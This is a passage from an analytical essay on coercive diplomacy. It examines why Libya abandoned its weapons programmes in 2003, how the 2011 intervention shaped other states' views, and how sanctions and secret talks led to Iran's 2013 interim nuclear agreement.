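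Economic pressure was also easing, with the UN sanctions suspended and oil revenue rising. Supporters of the sanctions explanation can answer that the remaining American sanctions still kept out the companies Libya most wanted. Jentleson and Whytock add that Libya expected to charge much more for oil and gas concessions if American companies joined the bidding. On this view, Qaddafi was thinking more about what Libya could gain once the sanctions were lifted than about the hardship they were causing.

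Leverett concluded that pressure works only if the target can also see what it will gain. But the gain he describes is the end of American sanctions, which on Pauly's definition is only the end of a punishment. So his account supports the claim that a target needs a believable way out of sanctions, but it doesn't show that Libya needed anything more.

### Three periods of American policy

Jentleson and Whytock argue that neither force nor diplomacy alone explains why Libya agreed. They divide American policy into three periods and ask whether the policy in each met their criteria of proportionality, reciprocity and coercive credibility, and whether Libya's domestic politics helped or hindered it.

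| | 1981–88 | 1989–98 | 1999–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | No: the real aim was to remove Qaddafi | Yes, from about 1991 | Yes |
| Reciprocity | No | No: Washington would not negotiate | Yes: each side answered the other's steps |
| Coercive credibility | Yes | Yes: UN sanctions and threats against chemical plants | Yes: US sanctions, intelligence and the example of Iraq |
| Politics inside Libya | Helped Qaddafi resist | Increasingly unstable | Favored a deal |
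| Result | Failure | Mixed | Success |

A believable threat was not enough to restrain Libya in the 1980s. Ronald Reagan later wrote that after the 1986 raid "we didn't hear much more from Qaddafi's terrorists", but MERIP's *Rogue Libya's Long Road* (2007) contrasts this claim with the Lockerbie bombing two years after the raid. In the 1990s two American threats curbed Libya's chemical weapons work but did not slow its nuclear programme. When Qaddafi feared an American attack on his chemical weapons plant at Rabta, he announced that a fire had destroyed it. The fire was a hoax, but production did stop. In 1996 the US defence secretary, William Perry, said the United States would not allow another plant, at Tarhuna, to begin production, and Libya halted construction.

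Meanwhile, Qaddafi's control at home was weakening. After a coup attempt in 1993, his government arrested about 2,000 people and executed six senior officers. Attacks by Islamist groups killed some 600 people between 1995 and 1998. Qaddafi and the United States now had a common enemy in al-Qaeda, which regarded him as no better than the Saudi monarchy. In 1998 Libya obtained the first Interpol arrest warrant for Osama bin Laden.

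Jentleson and Whytock call elites that block outside pressure "circuit breakers" and elites that pass it on "transmission belts". In the 1980s the revolutionary committees, which Qaddafi had set up to mobilize supporters and crush opponents, were circuit breakers. By the mid-1990s officials who wanted foreign investment were arguing openly with hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West. Qaddafi stayed out of the argument until 1998, then sided with the reformers and declared that "the fashion now is the free market and investments".

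Libya still had hard-liners who defended the nuclear programme. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer identifies them as radicals who wanted it to protect a revolutionary foreign policy, groups in the military, and officials who allegedly profited from the black-market deals. The Libyan negotiators reportedly wanted secrecy in the final weeks because they feared these people too.

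This is the most complete of the explanations, but comparing three periods in one country cannot show which of its parts mattered most. Between the second period and the third, Washington began to negotiate, reformers gained influence in Tripoli, al-Qaeda attacked the United States, and the CIA infiltrated Khan's network. The successful period also includes Libya's most ambitious nuclear purchases. The framework therefore explains why a deal became possible better than it explains why Qaddafi agreed in December 2003. Jentleson and Whytock say that force was a factor, though "probably not the most important one".

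### Whether it was safe to confess

*They Will Laugh at Us* addresses a different question, which is why Libya made no nuclear concession for seventeen years even though it believed American threats from 1986 onwards. Pauly attributes the first twelve years to the size of the American demand, since the United States wanted Qaddafi gone and that left nothing to bargain over. After 1998 the United States no longer sought his removal, but Qaddafi was not convinced that its aim had changed.

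Jentleson and Whytock think that the United States gave up on regime change earlier, in about 1991, when the first President Bush suspended covert efforts to overthrow Qaddafi. If they are right, Libya held out for most of the 1990s against a demand its government could have survived, so the size of the demand cannot explain its refusal. The two views are closer than they look, because Washington may have changed its aim in 1991 without anyone in Tripoli believing it. Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer that after the Lockerbie charges they feared an attempt to overthrow the government.

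The Iraq war made Qaddafi more wary of confessing. Secretary of State Colin Powell had used intelligence about banned weapons to argue for the war at the UN, and Qaddafi could see that confessing would give the Americans a stronger case against him than they had ever had against Saddam. He told Shalgham, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." Saif al-Islam later said his father "suspected an ambush".

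According to Pauly, the Americans and British overcame this by showing the Libyans how much they already knew. Libya conceded more as they revealed more, first after the seizure of the *BBC China* and then after the recording of Khan. With missiles too, Libyan officials left out key sites until American intelligence persuaded them to disclose several dozen, including a secret production line for Scud C missiles built with North Korean help.

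These disclosures were also threats. A Libyan transcript of the November meeting, which British journalists found after Qaddafi's fall, records Kappes saying that in other circumstances Powell might have talked about this information at the UN. Kappes then returned to the aim of restoring relations. Jentleson and Whytock say that seizing the ship made coercion more credible, because the Libyans "saw how much we knew". Libya may have confessed because it had become safe to do so or because it saw no hope in further denial, and the sequence of disclosure and admission fits both explanations.

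Qaddafi's hesitation after Saddam's capture is better evidence for deciding between the two readings. The capture made the threat to him more vivid, so if threats moved him, he should have hurried to finish the deal. Instead he held back until Blair had reassured him. The decision to keep the *BBC China* interception secret also fits Pauly's account, since a press conference would have put more pressure on Libya and reassured it less.

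This argument has weaknesses, however. Much of the evidence that discretion reassured Qaddafi comes from Saif al-Islam, who also told Miller that he had initiated giving up the weapons, a claim no diplomat believed. Pauly acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Tripoli saw the exclusion of hard-liners such as Bolton. Blair's final reassurance was also slight. Knowing that Libya agreed may make it too easy to conclude that it must have felt reassured.

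### A programme that did not work

Qaddafi may have given up very little. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a programme whose scientists often failed to turn up for work. The government had too few scientists to dismiss them, and it relied on foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike in 1977. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet research reactor. Work on centrifuges throughout the 1980s produced nothing.

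Her explanation is political. In the 1970s Qaddafi dismantled most of Libya's state institutions so that nobody could use them against him, which left the state unable to plan or supervise a complicated technical project. It also left him unable to find out how the project was going, since he knew nothing about nuclear science and his scientists told him only what suited them.

If Qaddafi didn't know the programme was failing, its failure can't have been his reason for giving it up. Libyan officials gave Braut-Hegghammer two incompatible accounts. Some said that Libya had hardly had a programme and had got a lot for giving it up. Senior figures, among them Saif al-Islam and the programme's head, Matuq Matuq, said that Libya had been about five years from a weapon. Matuq told Miller that ending the programme "was like killing my own baby". Braut-Hegghammer considers the five-year estimate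 unrealistic but thinks those who gave it may have believed it.

Matuq also gave Miller a reason for ending the program that was unrelated to its progress. Libya had no missile that could reach the United States, and he thought a country was better off with no deterrent than with one it couldn't deliver. He may have found this justification afterwards, since Libya had the same problem when it placed its order with Khan.

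The programme had been failing for three decades, so its weakness alone can't explain why Libya agreed in 2003. But Khan was supplying nearly everything, and the seizure of the *BBC China* that year showed the Libyans that his network was no longer secret. Tobey suggests that intelligence this good probably convinced them they could not have built a bomb even if they had tried.

### Events that fit every explanation

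Two of the most quoted events therefore do little to settle the dispute. Libya made its approach in March 2003 as troops gathered in Kuwait, but also as the Lockerbie settlement neared completion, leaving the weapons as the main obstacle to ending American sanctions. Blair had written to Qaddafi the previous October to propose talks. Saif al-Islam gave a commercial motive too, telling Miller that the weapons were a "card" and that the invasion of Iraq was the best time to play it.

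In the simple model, the October seizure made compliance more attractive. It lowered V, the value of the programme, by exposing Khan's network. It raised q_d, the chance of punishment for refusing, by proving that Libya was still buying. And if Saif al-Islam is right about the effect of keeping the seizure quiet, q_c, the chance of punishment after complying, also fell.

A combination of these explanations is probably close to the truth. Pressure gave Libya a reason to change course, the prospect of normal relations gave it something to gain, and the long Lockerbie negotiations built some confidence that the other side would deliver. That combination would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. However, this account fits the evidence easily because it includes every proposed cause, and it doesn't show that each one was necessary.

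The claim that sanctions worked only alongside inducements is especially hard to test in Libya's case. Sanctions without a clear way out were in force from 1986 to 1998, and the nuclear programme continued. But the United States had not tied those sanctions to nuclear weapons, so by continuing the programme Libya was hardly refusing a nuclear bargain. Nor did anyone try offering Libya inducements without sanctions.

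Some evidence suggests that Libya hoped for more than sanctions relief. According to the Wilson Center article, those who wanted to end the programme persuaded Qaddafi partly by predicting an economic revival and partly by citing what they took to be promises of further support. American and British negotiators had signalled that they would sell Libya military equipment. Exactly what they said remains unclear, and Bush had given them little room to promise anything. Libya may therefore have disarmed partly because it expected inducements that nobody had firmly offered.

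### Complaints about the rewards

Libyan officials were disappointed long before 2011. Many of those Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated. Sanctions had ended without the economic revival they had hoped for, and they thought other governments still treated Libya as a second-class member of international organizations. The nuclear historian Ludovica Castelli, in a Stimson Center essay for the agreement's twentieth anniversary, dates the frustration to late 2004. By then Libya had not received the security assurances and weapons sales it expected, and it was getting little of the help it wanted with civilian nuclear power.

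Abdellahi El Obeidi, who ran the Libyan foreign ministry's European division, told Miller in March 2006 that giving up the weapons "alone should have been enough" for normal relations with the United States. Washington restored full diplomatic relations two months later, so most of the interviews took place when the Libyans were most impatient. The Libyans complained of delay, but Jentleson and Whytock saw a steady exchange of steps.

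The Libyans resented American boasting that the Iraq war had made them disarm. They had wanted to avoid any suggestion that they acted for fear of ending up like Saddam, and they pointed out that the talks had begun before the invasion. Whenever Bush's officials credited the war, they embarrassed Qaddafi in front of Libyans and other Arab governments. Bush and Blair hoped that other states would copy Libya, but the Bush administration's favorite explanation for Libya's disarmament made the example less attractive.

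### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011 an uprising broke out against Qaddafi, and his forces tried to crush it. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorized governments to use "all necessary measures" short of occupation to protect civilians. Ten members voted for the resolution, and five abstained, including Russia and China. American, British and French forces began attacking two days later, and NATO soon took command. The air campaign continued until the rebels won. On 20 October rebels captured and killed Qaddafi near his home town of Sirte after NATO aircraft struck his convoy.

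The 2003 agreement barely figured in the American decision to intervene in 2011. Pauly compares the memoirs of Barack Obama and his advisers, who argued mainly about preventing a massacre and supporting democratic protest. Only three of the accounts mention non-proliferation. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might persuade countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons for protection, but the discussion moved on. None of the senior officials, including those who opposed the intervention, appears to have mentioned the agreement.

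### Whether the intervention broke a promise

Pauly concludes that Britain broke the commitment in its 2006 letter and that the United States broke its negotiators' repeated assurances that they wanted a change of policy, not regime. Burns, who had given some of those assurances, wrote in his memoir that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the intervention can reply that the promises of 2003 did not cover how Qaddafi treated Libyans. The United States had promised not to punish him over his weapons if he gave them up, and it kept that promise. He was attacked in 2011 because he was turning his army on his own population. Britain's letter repeated a rule from the UN Charter, which also lets the Security Council authorize force.

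This is a convincing defence of the first air strikes. A coercive assurance covers the conduct that the coercer is trying to change, and Pauly has to stretch the idea to make it cover a civil war eight years later. The defence is less convincing for what followed. The Council had authorized the protection of civilians, not the removal of a government, and Britain's letter was a security assurance that wasn't tied to any particular demand. The case against Britain is therefore stronger than the case against the United States. Qaddafi also broke the bargain by hiding chemical munitions, but they were discovered too late to influence anyone's decision to attack.

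Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest considerations in 2003 was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to back a popular uprising later. He said this at least five years before the 2011 uprising, so his account isn't hindsight. Libya asked for a guarantee against this kind of threat, failed to get one and disarmed anyway.

It is less clear that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Qaddafi. Braut-Hegghammer thinks other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a Libya with nuclear weapons, but her research suggests that Libya was unlikely to have built any by 2011, so he gave up a small chance of a deterrent.

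### The lesson other governments drew

A government considering a similar bargain will notice that the ruler who disarmed is dead, and may not care whether the intervention technically broke a promise. Saif al-Islam told Russian television in 2011 that the lesson for any country was to be strong and never to trust NATO, whose members could change their minds overnight.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew the same lesson almost at once. In remarks quoted in the Stimson Center essay, he mocked Qaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in response to "empty threats". Khamenei compared the rewards to candy given to a child, and said that Iran had expanded its own nuclear work instead. North Korea called the Libyan deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency said that Saddam and Qaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving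 up their nuclear programmes.

By 2018 the phrase "Libya model" could mean either Libya's disarmament or Qaddafi's fall in 2011. In April John Bolton, now Donald Trump's national security adviser, said that he had the Libya model of 2003 and 2004 in mind for talks with North Korea, meaning that it should hand over its whole programme before it got relief. North Korean officials thought he was referring to Qaddafi's fall, and said they might pull out of a planned summit. Trump then said that Libya was not his model, but he was evidently thinking of the 2011 war, because he added that North Korea would probably suffer something similar if it refused a deal. After his vice president, Mike Pence, repeated the comparison and a North Korean official insulted Pence for it, Trump cancelled the summit, but he met Kim Jong Un three weeks later.

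None of this shows that Qaddafi's fate caused other governments to keep their programmes. North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, five years before the intervention. Braut-Hegghammer thought it was clear even before 2011 that other states would be reluctant to follow Libya's example, given how disappointed the Libyans were.

Qaddafi's fall in 2011 did not make such bargains impossible. Iran accepted an interim agreement in November 2013, two years after his death, and the full nuclear deal in July 2015. Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, allowed both even though he had ridiculed Qaddafi for trusting the West. Libya's example may still have made Iran less willing to hand over everything at the start. Iran kept its centrifuges and its ability to enrich uranium, whereas Libya had kept nothing. But Iran had insisted on its right to enrich since long before the Libyan uprising,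 and it had a working programme to bargain with, so Libya's example may explain little of that difference.

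## Iran under pressure, from 2002 to the interim agreement of 2013

In August 2002 the public learned that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran also seemed to be building a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. Over the next eleven years American, European and UN officials tried different mixes of threats and offers. Most failed, and those failures help to show what was needed to reach the interim agreement of November 2013.

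### European offers, 2003 to 2005

Besides Natanz, Iran was hiding a project to build nuclear weapons, called the AMAD Plan. Pauly's Iran chapter draws on documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, which show that Iran's leaders decided to build the weapons in 1999 or early 2000. They wanted five warheads and meant to test a device by 2003. Late in 2003 they stopped most of this work and split the rest into projects they could deny or pass off as civilian. Earlier that year, American troops had conquered Iraq in three weeks over weapons that turned out not to exist, and Iran had a real programme. Pauly attributes Iran's partial concession to threats alone.

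Iran made its public concessions to Britain, France and Germany. The United States wanted the IAEA to refer Iran to the UN Security Council at once, but the Europeans kept that threat in reserve and offered trade. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to follow the Additional Protocol. In the Paris Agreement of November 2004 it promised to continue the suspension while the two sides negotiated "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful, in return for economic and nuclear cooperation and commitments on security. The two sides understood these terms differently, according to the think tank BASIC (2018). The Europeans focused on getting Iran to dismantle the sensitive parts of its programme, while Iran wanted a solution based on inspections and its legal rights.

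Hossein Mousavian, the Iranian team's spokesman, recalls in *The Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2012) that Iran offered to cap enrichment at 5 percent, export the product or turn it into fuel rods, and accept snap inspections. The French ambassador told him that any enrichment in Iran was an American red line the Europeans could not cross. According to Inter Press Service's summary of his memoir, Mousavian also floated a plan to run some 3,000 centrifuges and export everything they made. Iran's leaders had not approved that plan, so it doesn't prove that they would have accepted it.

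The Europeans made their full offer on 5 August 2005. The text, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives* (2005), promised support for Iran's entry to the World Trade Organization, access to the market for civilian reactors, and a five-year reserve of reactor fuel held in a third country. In return, Iran would make a binding commitment to give up enrichment and all other fuel work. Ministers would review the agreement every ten years but could change it only if both sides agreed, so the Europeans could have kept the ban in place indefinitely.

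Iran rejected the offer the same day and called it an insult. It had already told the IAEA on 1 August that it would resume converting uranium at Isfahan, the step before enrichment. According to the Acronym Institute, the Europeans complained that Iran had acted without waiting for their proposals, and Iran replied that the suspension had always been temporary. The hard-line Mahmoud Ahmadinejad did not become president until 3 August, two days after Iran gave notice.

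Pauly blames the failure mainly on the absence of the United States, since Iran had no reason to think a deal with the Europeans would restrain the Americans. The offer supports this explanation, because it could not lift American sanctions. Its most specific security assurance was that Britain and France would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, which was not Iran's main worry. But the Europeans were also asking Iran to give up its whole enrichment programme for benefits that were mostly promises of future cooperation, and Iran might have refused those terms even from a coercer it trusted.

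Both sides also misjudged each other. Mousavian said at the Carnegie Endowment (2012) that Western governments thought Iran was negotiating out of fear and so refused to settle for less than all their demands, while Iran believed that nobody could take its case to the Security Council. Iran's secrecy made this worse. According to the Atlantic Council's account of the memoir, Iran's own negotiators did not know in 2003 that their government had obtained drawings of an advanced centrifuge from Pakistan.

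### UN sanctions and the demand for suspension

Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006 and stopped following the Additional Protocol. On 4 February the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council. In July the Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran refused, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions.

| Resolution | Date | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 | December 2006 | A ban on trade useful to the nuclear and missile programmes; asset freezes on people and companies involved |
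| 1747 | March 2007 | A ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 | March 2008 | Travel bans; a call for governments to watch their dealings with Iranian banks |
| 1929 | June 2010 | A ban on selling Iran major weapons; tighter financial restrictions; a reference to the link between oil revenue and the nuclear programme |

None of these resolutions stopped Iran from selling oil. The United States added to the early ones by barring Iranian banks from even indirect access to its financial system. Hassan Rouhani, a former chief nuclear negotiator who later became president, estimated that this and similar British and Australian measures raised the cost of Iran's imports by 10 to 30 percent.

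In June 2006 the United States joined the three Europeans, Russia and China in offering Iran a new package alongside the sanctions. The six governments accepted that a final agreement might let Iran enrich uranium on its own soil, but they required it to suspend enrichment before talks could begin. When reporters asked about Iran's safety, the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that "security assurances are not on the table". Iran refused this package and a later one.

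Pauly argues that these refusals came from a lack of assurance. Iran's representative told the IAEA board that his government had concluded that no number of concessions would save it from sanctions. Iran had good reason to say this publicly whether or not its leaders believed it. But it was bound to be suspicious of a demand to suspend enrichment again as a precondition for talks, because it had already done so for more than two years without getting the agreement it wanted.

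### The failed fuel swaps

Barack Obama took office in January 2009, offered talks without preconditions and put new sanctions on hold. He wrote twice to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Khamenei answered the first one, but his answer did not take up Obama's proposal to negotiate. In September 2009 the United States and its allies revealed that Iran was building another secret enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain.

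In October the six powers proposed an exchange. Iran needed fuel enriched to about 20 percent for the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. It would send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad and get finished fuel back, without having to suspend enrichment. The shipment was most of Iran's stock, so for a while it would not have had enough left to enrich further for a bomb.

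Iran's negotiators agreed to the offer and then withdrew. Ahmadinejad liked the idea, but he had just faced a disputed election and mass protests, and rivals accused him of weakness. Mousavian says the negotiators had failed to coordinate with Khamenei. Divisions in Tehran therefore defeated an offer that required much less of Iran than the European one. This attempt came closest of all to offering an inducement without new pressure, although the old sanctions stayed in force.

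In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent itself, which is about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapon grade. Mousavian says Iran offered to stop if the West supplied the fuel rods, and that the West refused. In May Brazil and Turkey, apparently believing they had American approval, got Iran to accept a version of the original swap. But Iran's stock had grown, so the swap's 1,200 kilograms was now only about half of it, and Iran meant to continue enriching to 20 percent. Washington rejected the deal, and the Security Council passed Resolution 1929 three weeks later.

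Mousavian presents this as one more Western refusal, but American officials thought Iran had turned them down first. In a news report reposted by FDD (2012), a Washington think tank that favors tough sanctions, Dennis Ross, then at the White House, said that the Iranians "had completely stiffed us". According to the report, Iran's refusal to deal helped Washington persuade Europe, Russia and China that it was time for tougher measures. In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*, William Burns (2016) likewise says that America's willingness to talk made the sanctions far more effective. So although the offer did not persuade Iran, it helped Washington win the cooperation from other countries that the sanctions needed.

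### How the sanctions of 2010 to 2012 worked

Oil brought in about 80 percent of Iran's export revenue. To export a cargo, Iran needed a buyer, a tanker, insurance for the tanker and a bank to handle the payment. The new sanctions made each of these harder to find.

The United States targeted banks first. Under CISADA, a law of July 2010, a foreign bank that did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks or the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, could lose access to the American financial system. Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions* explains that the penalties for settling oil trades through Iran's central bank came from a defence spending law that Obama signed on 31 December 2011, although Pauly says CISADA covered the central bank.

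The 2011 law exempted banks from its penalties if their country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. The exemption lasted six months, and the country had to cut its purchases again to renew it, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Crippling Sanctions*. This let big customers such as China, India and Japan cut their purchases gradually, with less risk of a sudden jump in the world oil price. It also meant Iran could expect to sell less oil every six months for as long as the dispute lasted.

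The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil from July 2012. Its members had bought about 450,000 barrels a day in 2011. A Carnegie Endowment analysis predicted in April 2012 that Iran would look for new buyers and that shipping companies and oil traders would probably help it evade the embargo. But the EU also barred European insurers, which covered most of the world's tanker fleet, from insuring tankers that carried Iranian oil. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) considered the insurance ban particularly effective because it forced Asian customers to halt imports for a time.

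In March 2012 the EU had also made SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries payment instructions between banks, disconnect the Iranian banks under EU sanctions. From February 2013 another American law stopped customers from paying Iran in hard currency. They had to keep the money in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend it on local goods but not bring it home. Banks that violated American sanctions risked large penalties. In 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion for violating those on Iran and other countries, according to GAO, the US government's auditor.

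Richard Nephew worked on these sanctions at the State Department and the White House, then served as the sanctions expert on the American negotiating team. In *The Art of Sanctions* he argues that sanctions need a strategy that responds to the target's behavior, and that a government must decide when sanctions have achieved all they can. A review in War on the Rocks credits him with considering a state's reasons for resisting as well as the pain it suffers.

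Other officials remember a less orderly process. They had thought far more about how to apply pressure than about how to end it. Gary Samore, Obama's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, told Pauly that there was "no mastermind of the sanctions regime" and that the United States had been adding sanctions since 1979. Robert Einhorn, who helped build the regime, said the promise to lift sanctions after a deal was only "implicit" in what he told America's partners.

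### What Iran lost and what it built

According to the EIA, Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. At their lowest, they were about 1.1 million. According to estimates Pauly collects, the currency lost 56 percent of its value between 2012 and 2014, inflation reached 40 percent, and the economy shrank by 9 percent. In September 2012 Ahmadinejad admitted on state television to "some problems in selling oil" (PBS 2012), but two weeks later his oil minister told parliament there were none.

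Sanctions caused only part of this damage, because Ahmadinejad's government also managed the economy badly. GAO found that from 2010 Iran did consistently worse than comparable countries. That makes a worldwide slump an unlikely explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effects of sanctions from those of bad policy. By one estimate, the economy was 10 to 15 percent smaller by 2015 than it would have been without the sanctions.

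Iran's nuclear programme grew throughout this period. Iran had installed a few hundred centrifuges when the first UN sanctions passed in December 2006. By mid-2012, Mousavian writes, it had about 10,000 centrifuges, more than 6,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 150 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. By November 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, so the number almost doubled in the period when sanctions hurt most. Only about half of the 19,000 were running.

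Mousavian argues that the pressure caused this growth. Each time the West punished Iran or turned down an offer, he says, Iran went further than it had intended. The 20 percent enrichment fits this argument, since Iran began it after the fuel swap collapsed and repeatedly offered to stop. Natanz does not fit it well, because Iran built the site in secret before anyone had imposed sanctions over it. The sanctions clearly didn't stop the programme. It is harder to say whether they slowed it, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them, or without the Stuxnet computer worm, which began destroying centrifuges in late 2009.

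### The secret talks in Oman

While the formal talks with the six powers made little progress, Iran and the United States opened a private channel through Oman. The fullest Iranian account comes from a 2015 interview with Ali Akbar Salehi, who had been Ahmadinejad's foreign minister, translated by MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media into English. Salehi says that in about 2011 an Omani official told him the Americans wanted to talk. He doubted it, so he sent back a note with four demands, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. The reply was that the Americans could easily settle all of them.

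Salehi then went to Khamenei, who said that the Americans had never kept their promises, but he allowed the talks provided they dealt only with the nuclear issue and did not drift into negotiation for its own sake. Salehi spent another eight months getting the rest of the government to cooperate.

The two sides met in Oman in the summer of 2012. Pauly writes that Saeed Jalili, the head of Iran's national security council, led the Iranian delegation. Salehi, who sent the delegation, says his deputy, Ali Asghar Khaji, led it. After a pause for the American election, the two sides met again in March 2013, with Burns leading the Americans. According to Salehi, Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, then wrote to Ahmadinejad that the Americans had recognized Iran's right to enrich.

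The Americans describe a more limited concession. Einhorn told Al-Monitor (2014) that the message was "that we are prepared to accept a limited enrichment program" as part of an otherwise acceptable deal. The United States never accepted that Iran had a legal right to enrich. The vagueness was useful because it let Salehi tell Khamenei that the Americans had met his main condition and let Obama say he had conceded no principle.

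Washington had come to think that it could not get Iran to give up enrichment entirely. Burns wrote in a 2015 article, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, that nobody could "wish or bomb away" what Iran had learned. The other five powers already favored allowing some enrichment, according to a book extract in ThePrint, and Obama believed that an attack would only give Iran a justification for building a bomb.

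Khamenei's office halted the talks before Iran's presidential election in June 2013. Rouhani won after a campaign in which he said it was good for centrifuges to spin as long as people's lives did too. Rouhani could hardly believe it when Salehi told him about the secret channel. According to Burns, the earlier Iranian negotiators had been cautious and seemed to have authority only to explore, but Rouhani's team had come to make a deal. By October the two sides had a draft.

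### The interim agreement

Iran and the six powers announced a renewable six-month agreement in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Their *Joint Plan of Action* (E3+3 and Iran, 2013) set out the following exchange.

| Iran would | The six powers would |
|---|---|
| Enrich no uranium above 5 percent | Stop trying to reduce Iran's oil sales further |
| Dilute half its 20 percent uranium and keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel | Let Iran bring home some of its oil money in instalments |
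| Install no more centrifuges and leave the idle ones idle | Suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars |
| Halt progress on the Arak reactor | License spare parts for civilian aircraft |
| Give inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow | Impose no new nuclear sanctions |

The relief was worth about $7 billion, according to the Associated Press' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). That was small next to the $160 billion in oil revenue that Pauly estimates Iran lost between 2012 and 2015. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, but buyers of Iranian oil no longer had to keep cutting their purchases. Iran kept all its centrifuges and went on enriching uranium to 5 percent during the talks, which the packages of 2006 to 2008 had not allowed. Under the plan, a final agreement would also include a "mutually defined enrichment programme".

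Each side could quickly undo most of what it had done under the interim deal. Burns thought the two sides could not have reached a full agreement in one step, and that the deal let each see whether the other would keep its word.

### Why Iran agreed

Neither the pressure nor the offers stayed constant over the decade.

| Years | Pressure | Offer | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | US troops in Iraq; threat of referral to the UN | Trade and reactor fuel for giving up enrichment | Suspended enrichment, then resumed |
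| 2006–08 | Limited UN sanctions | A larger package, but only after suspension | Refused and expanded |
| 2009 | No major new sanctions | Talks without preconditions; the fuel swap | Agreed, then withdrew |
| 2010 to mid-2012 | Sanctions on banks, then on oil | Small concessions, such as aircraft parts | Expanded, but offered to stop 20 percent enrichment |
| Mid-2012 to 2013 | Oil and bank sanctions in full force | Limited enrichment and partial relief | Interim agreement |

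The oil measures took full effect in mid-2012, at about the time the Oman meetings began, so the pressure increased as the offer improved. The better offer is therefore a less obvious explanation for Iran's change of course than it would be if the pressure had been the same in the last two periods.

Burns and many other American officials believe that sanctions led Iran to negotiate. Salehi says that one of his motives was the hardship ordinary Iranians were suffering, and Rouhani's election suggests that voters agreed. Some Iranians deny that sanctions were the reason. According to one account, translated by MEMRI and reposted by IMRA, the talks began because Sultan Qaboos asked Khamenei to trust the Americans once more, "and not on the basis of sanctions". But Iran's leaders could hardly have admitted to giving way under pressure. Still, the first contacts date from 2011, before the oil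 sanctions, and sanctions alone can't explain why Iran insisted on enrichment as a test of whether the talks were serious.

Some members of Congress thought that since sanctions had worked so well, keeping them on would have won more. Iran's falling oil revenue gives this some support, and nobody can rule it out. But Iran was adding centrifuges faster than ever, so waiting had drawbacks for the United States too. The sanctions also depended on China, India and others buying less Iranian oil than they wanted, and they might have stopped holding back if Washington had turned down a reasonable deal. Politico's *The Iranian Negotiating Tactic the Trump Administration Doesn't Get* (2025), which is no friendlier to Tehran, argues that sanctions have never made the Islamic Republic give up its nuclear ambitions.

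Mousavian's account suggests that the decisive change was in the American position, and that the concession on enrichment opened the way to a deal the West could have had in 2005. Nephew disagrees, and told Pauly that Iran had "pocketed" the idea of keeping enrichment long before 2013. The six powers had said in 2008 that Iran would end up with the same rights as any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that statement made no difference for five years. Burns recalled that officials had argued less about whether to concede enrichment than about when.

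I think Nephew understates what was new. Under the packages offered from 2006 to 2008, Iran had to stop enriching before it might be allowed to enrich later, whereas in 2013 it could negotiate without stopping. That difference probably mattered a good deal in Tehran, given how the 2003 suspension had ended. Still, the same deal may not have been available in 2005, because Iran was then hiding weapons research and Mousavian's most generous proposal did not have his leaders' approval.

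The enrichment offer, which Pauly treats as an inducement, is better described as a smaller demand, because it gave Iran nothing it did not already have. In the simple model, it lowers V, the value of what the target must give up, and leaves R, the benefit on offer, unchanged. Iran's decision is therefore weak evidence that a state needs a new benefit before it will concede. It is better evidence for Jentleson and Whytock's criterion of proportionality, because a deal followed once the United States asked for less.

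Iran's growing capability helped to shrink that demand. Iran had been told to have no centrifuges when it had a few hundred, but by the time it had 19,000, it faced a proposal for limits. It could also now trade away things it had acquired under sanctions, above all its 20 percent enriched uranium, without touching the core of the programme. This is an uncomfortable finding for a government trying to stop a technology from spreading, because it suggests that Iran got better terms by continuing to build, even though doing so cost it years of lost oil revenue.

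Iranian politics explains the speed of the agreement better than it explains the decision to talk. Khamenei approved the Oman channel while Ahmadinejad was president, more than a year before Rouhani's election. But the channel produced little until the president, the foreign minister and the national security council all wanted the same thing. In 2009, disagreements among those offices had been enough to stop a deal.

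Pauly's own explanation is that Iran finally believed it could escape punishment by complying. Part of his evidence is that the United States restricted the talks to the nuclear issue so that disputes over terrorism or missiles would not block sanctions relief. But according to Salehi, Khamenei set the same condition himself, to avoid discussing wider relations with the United States. The restriction may still have reassured Iran.

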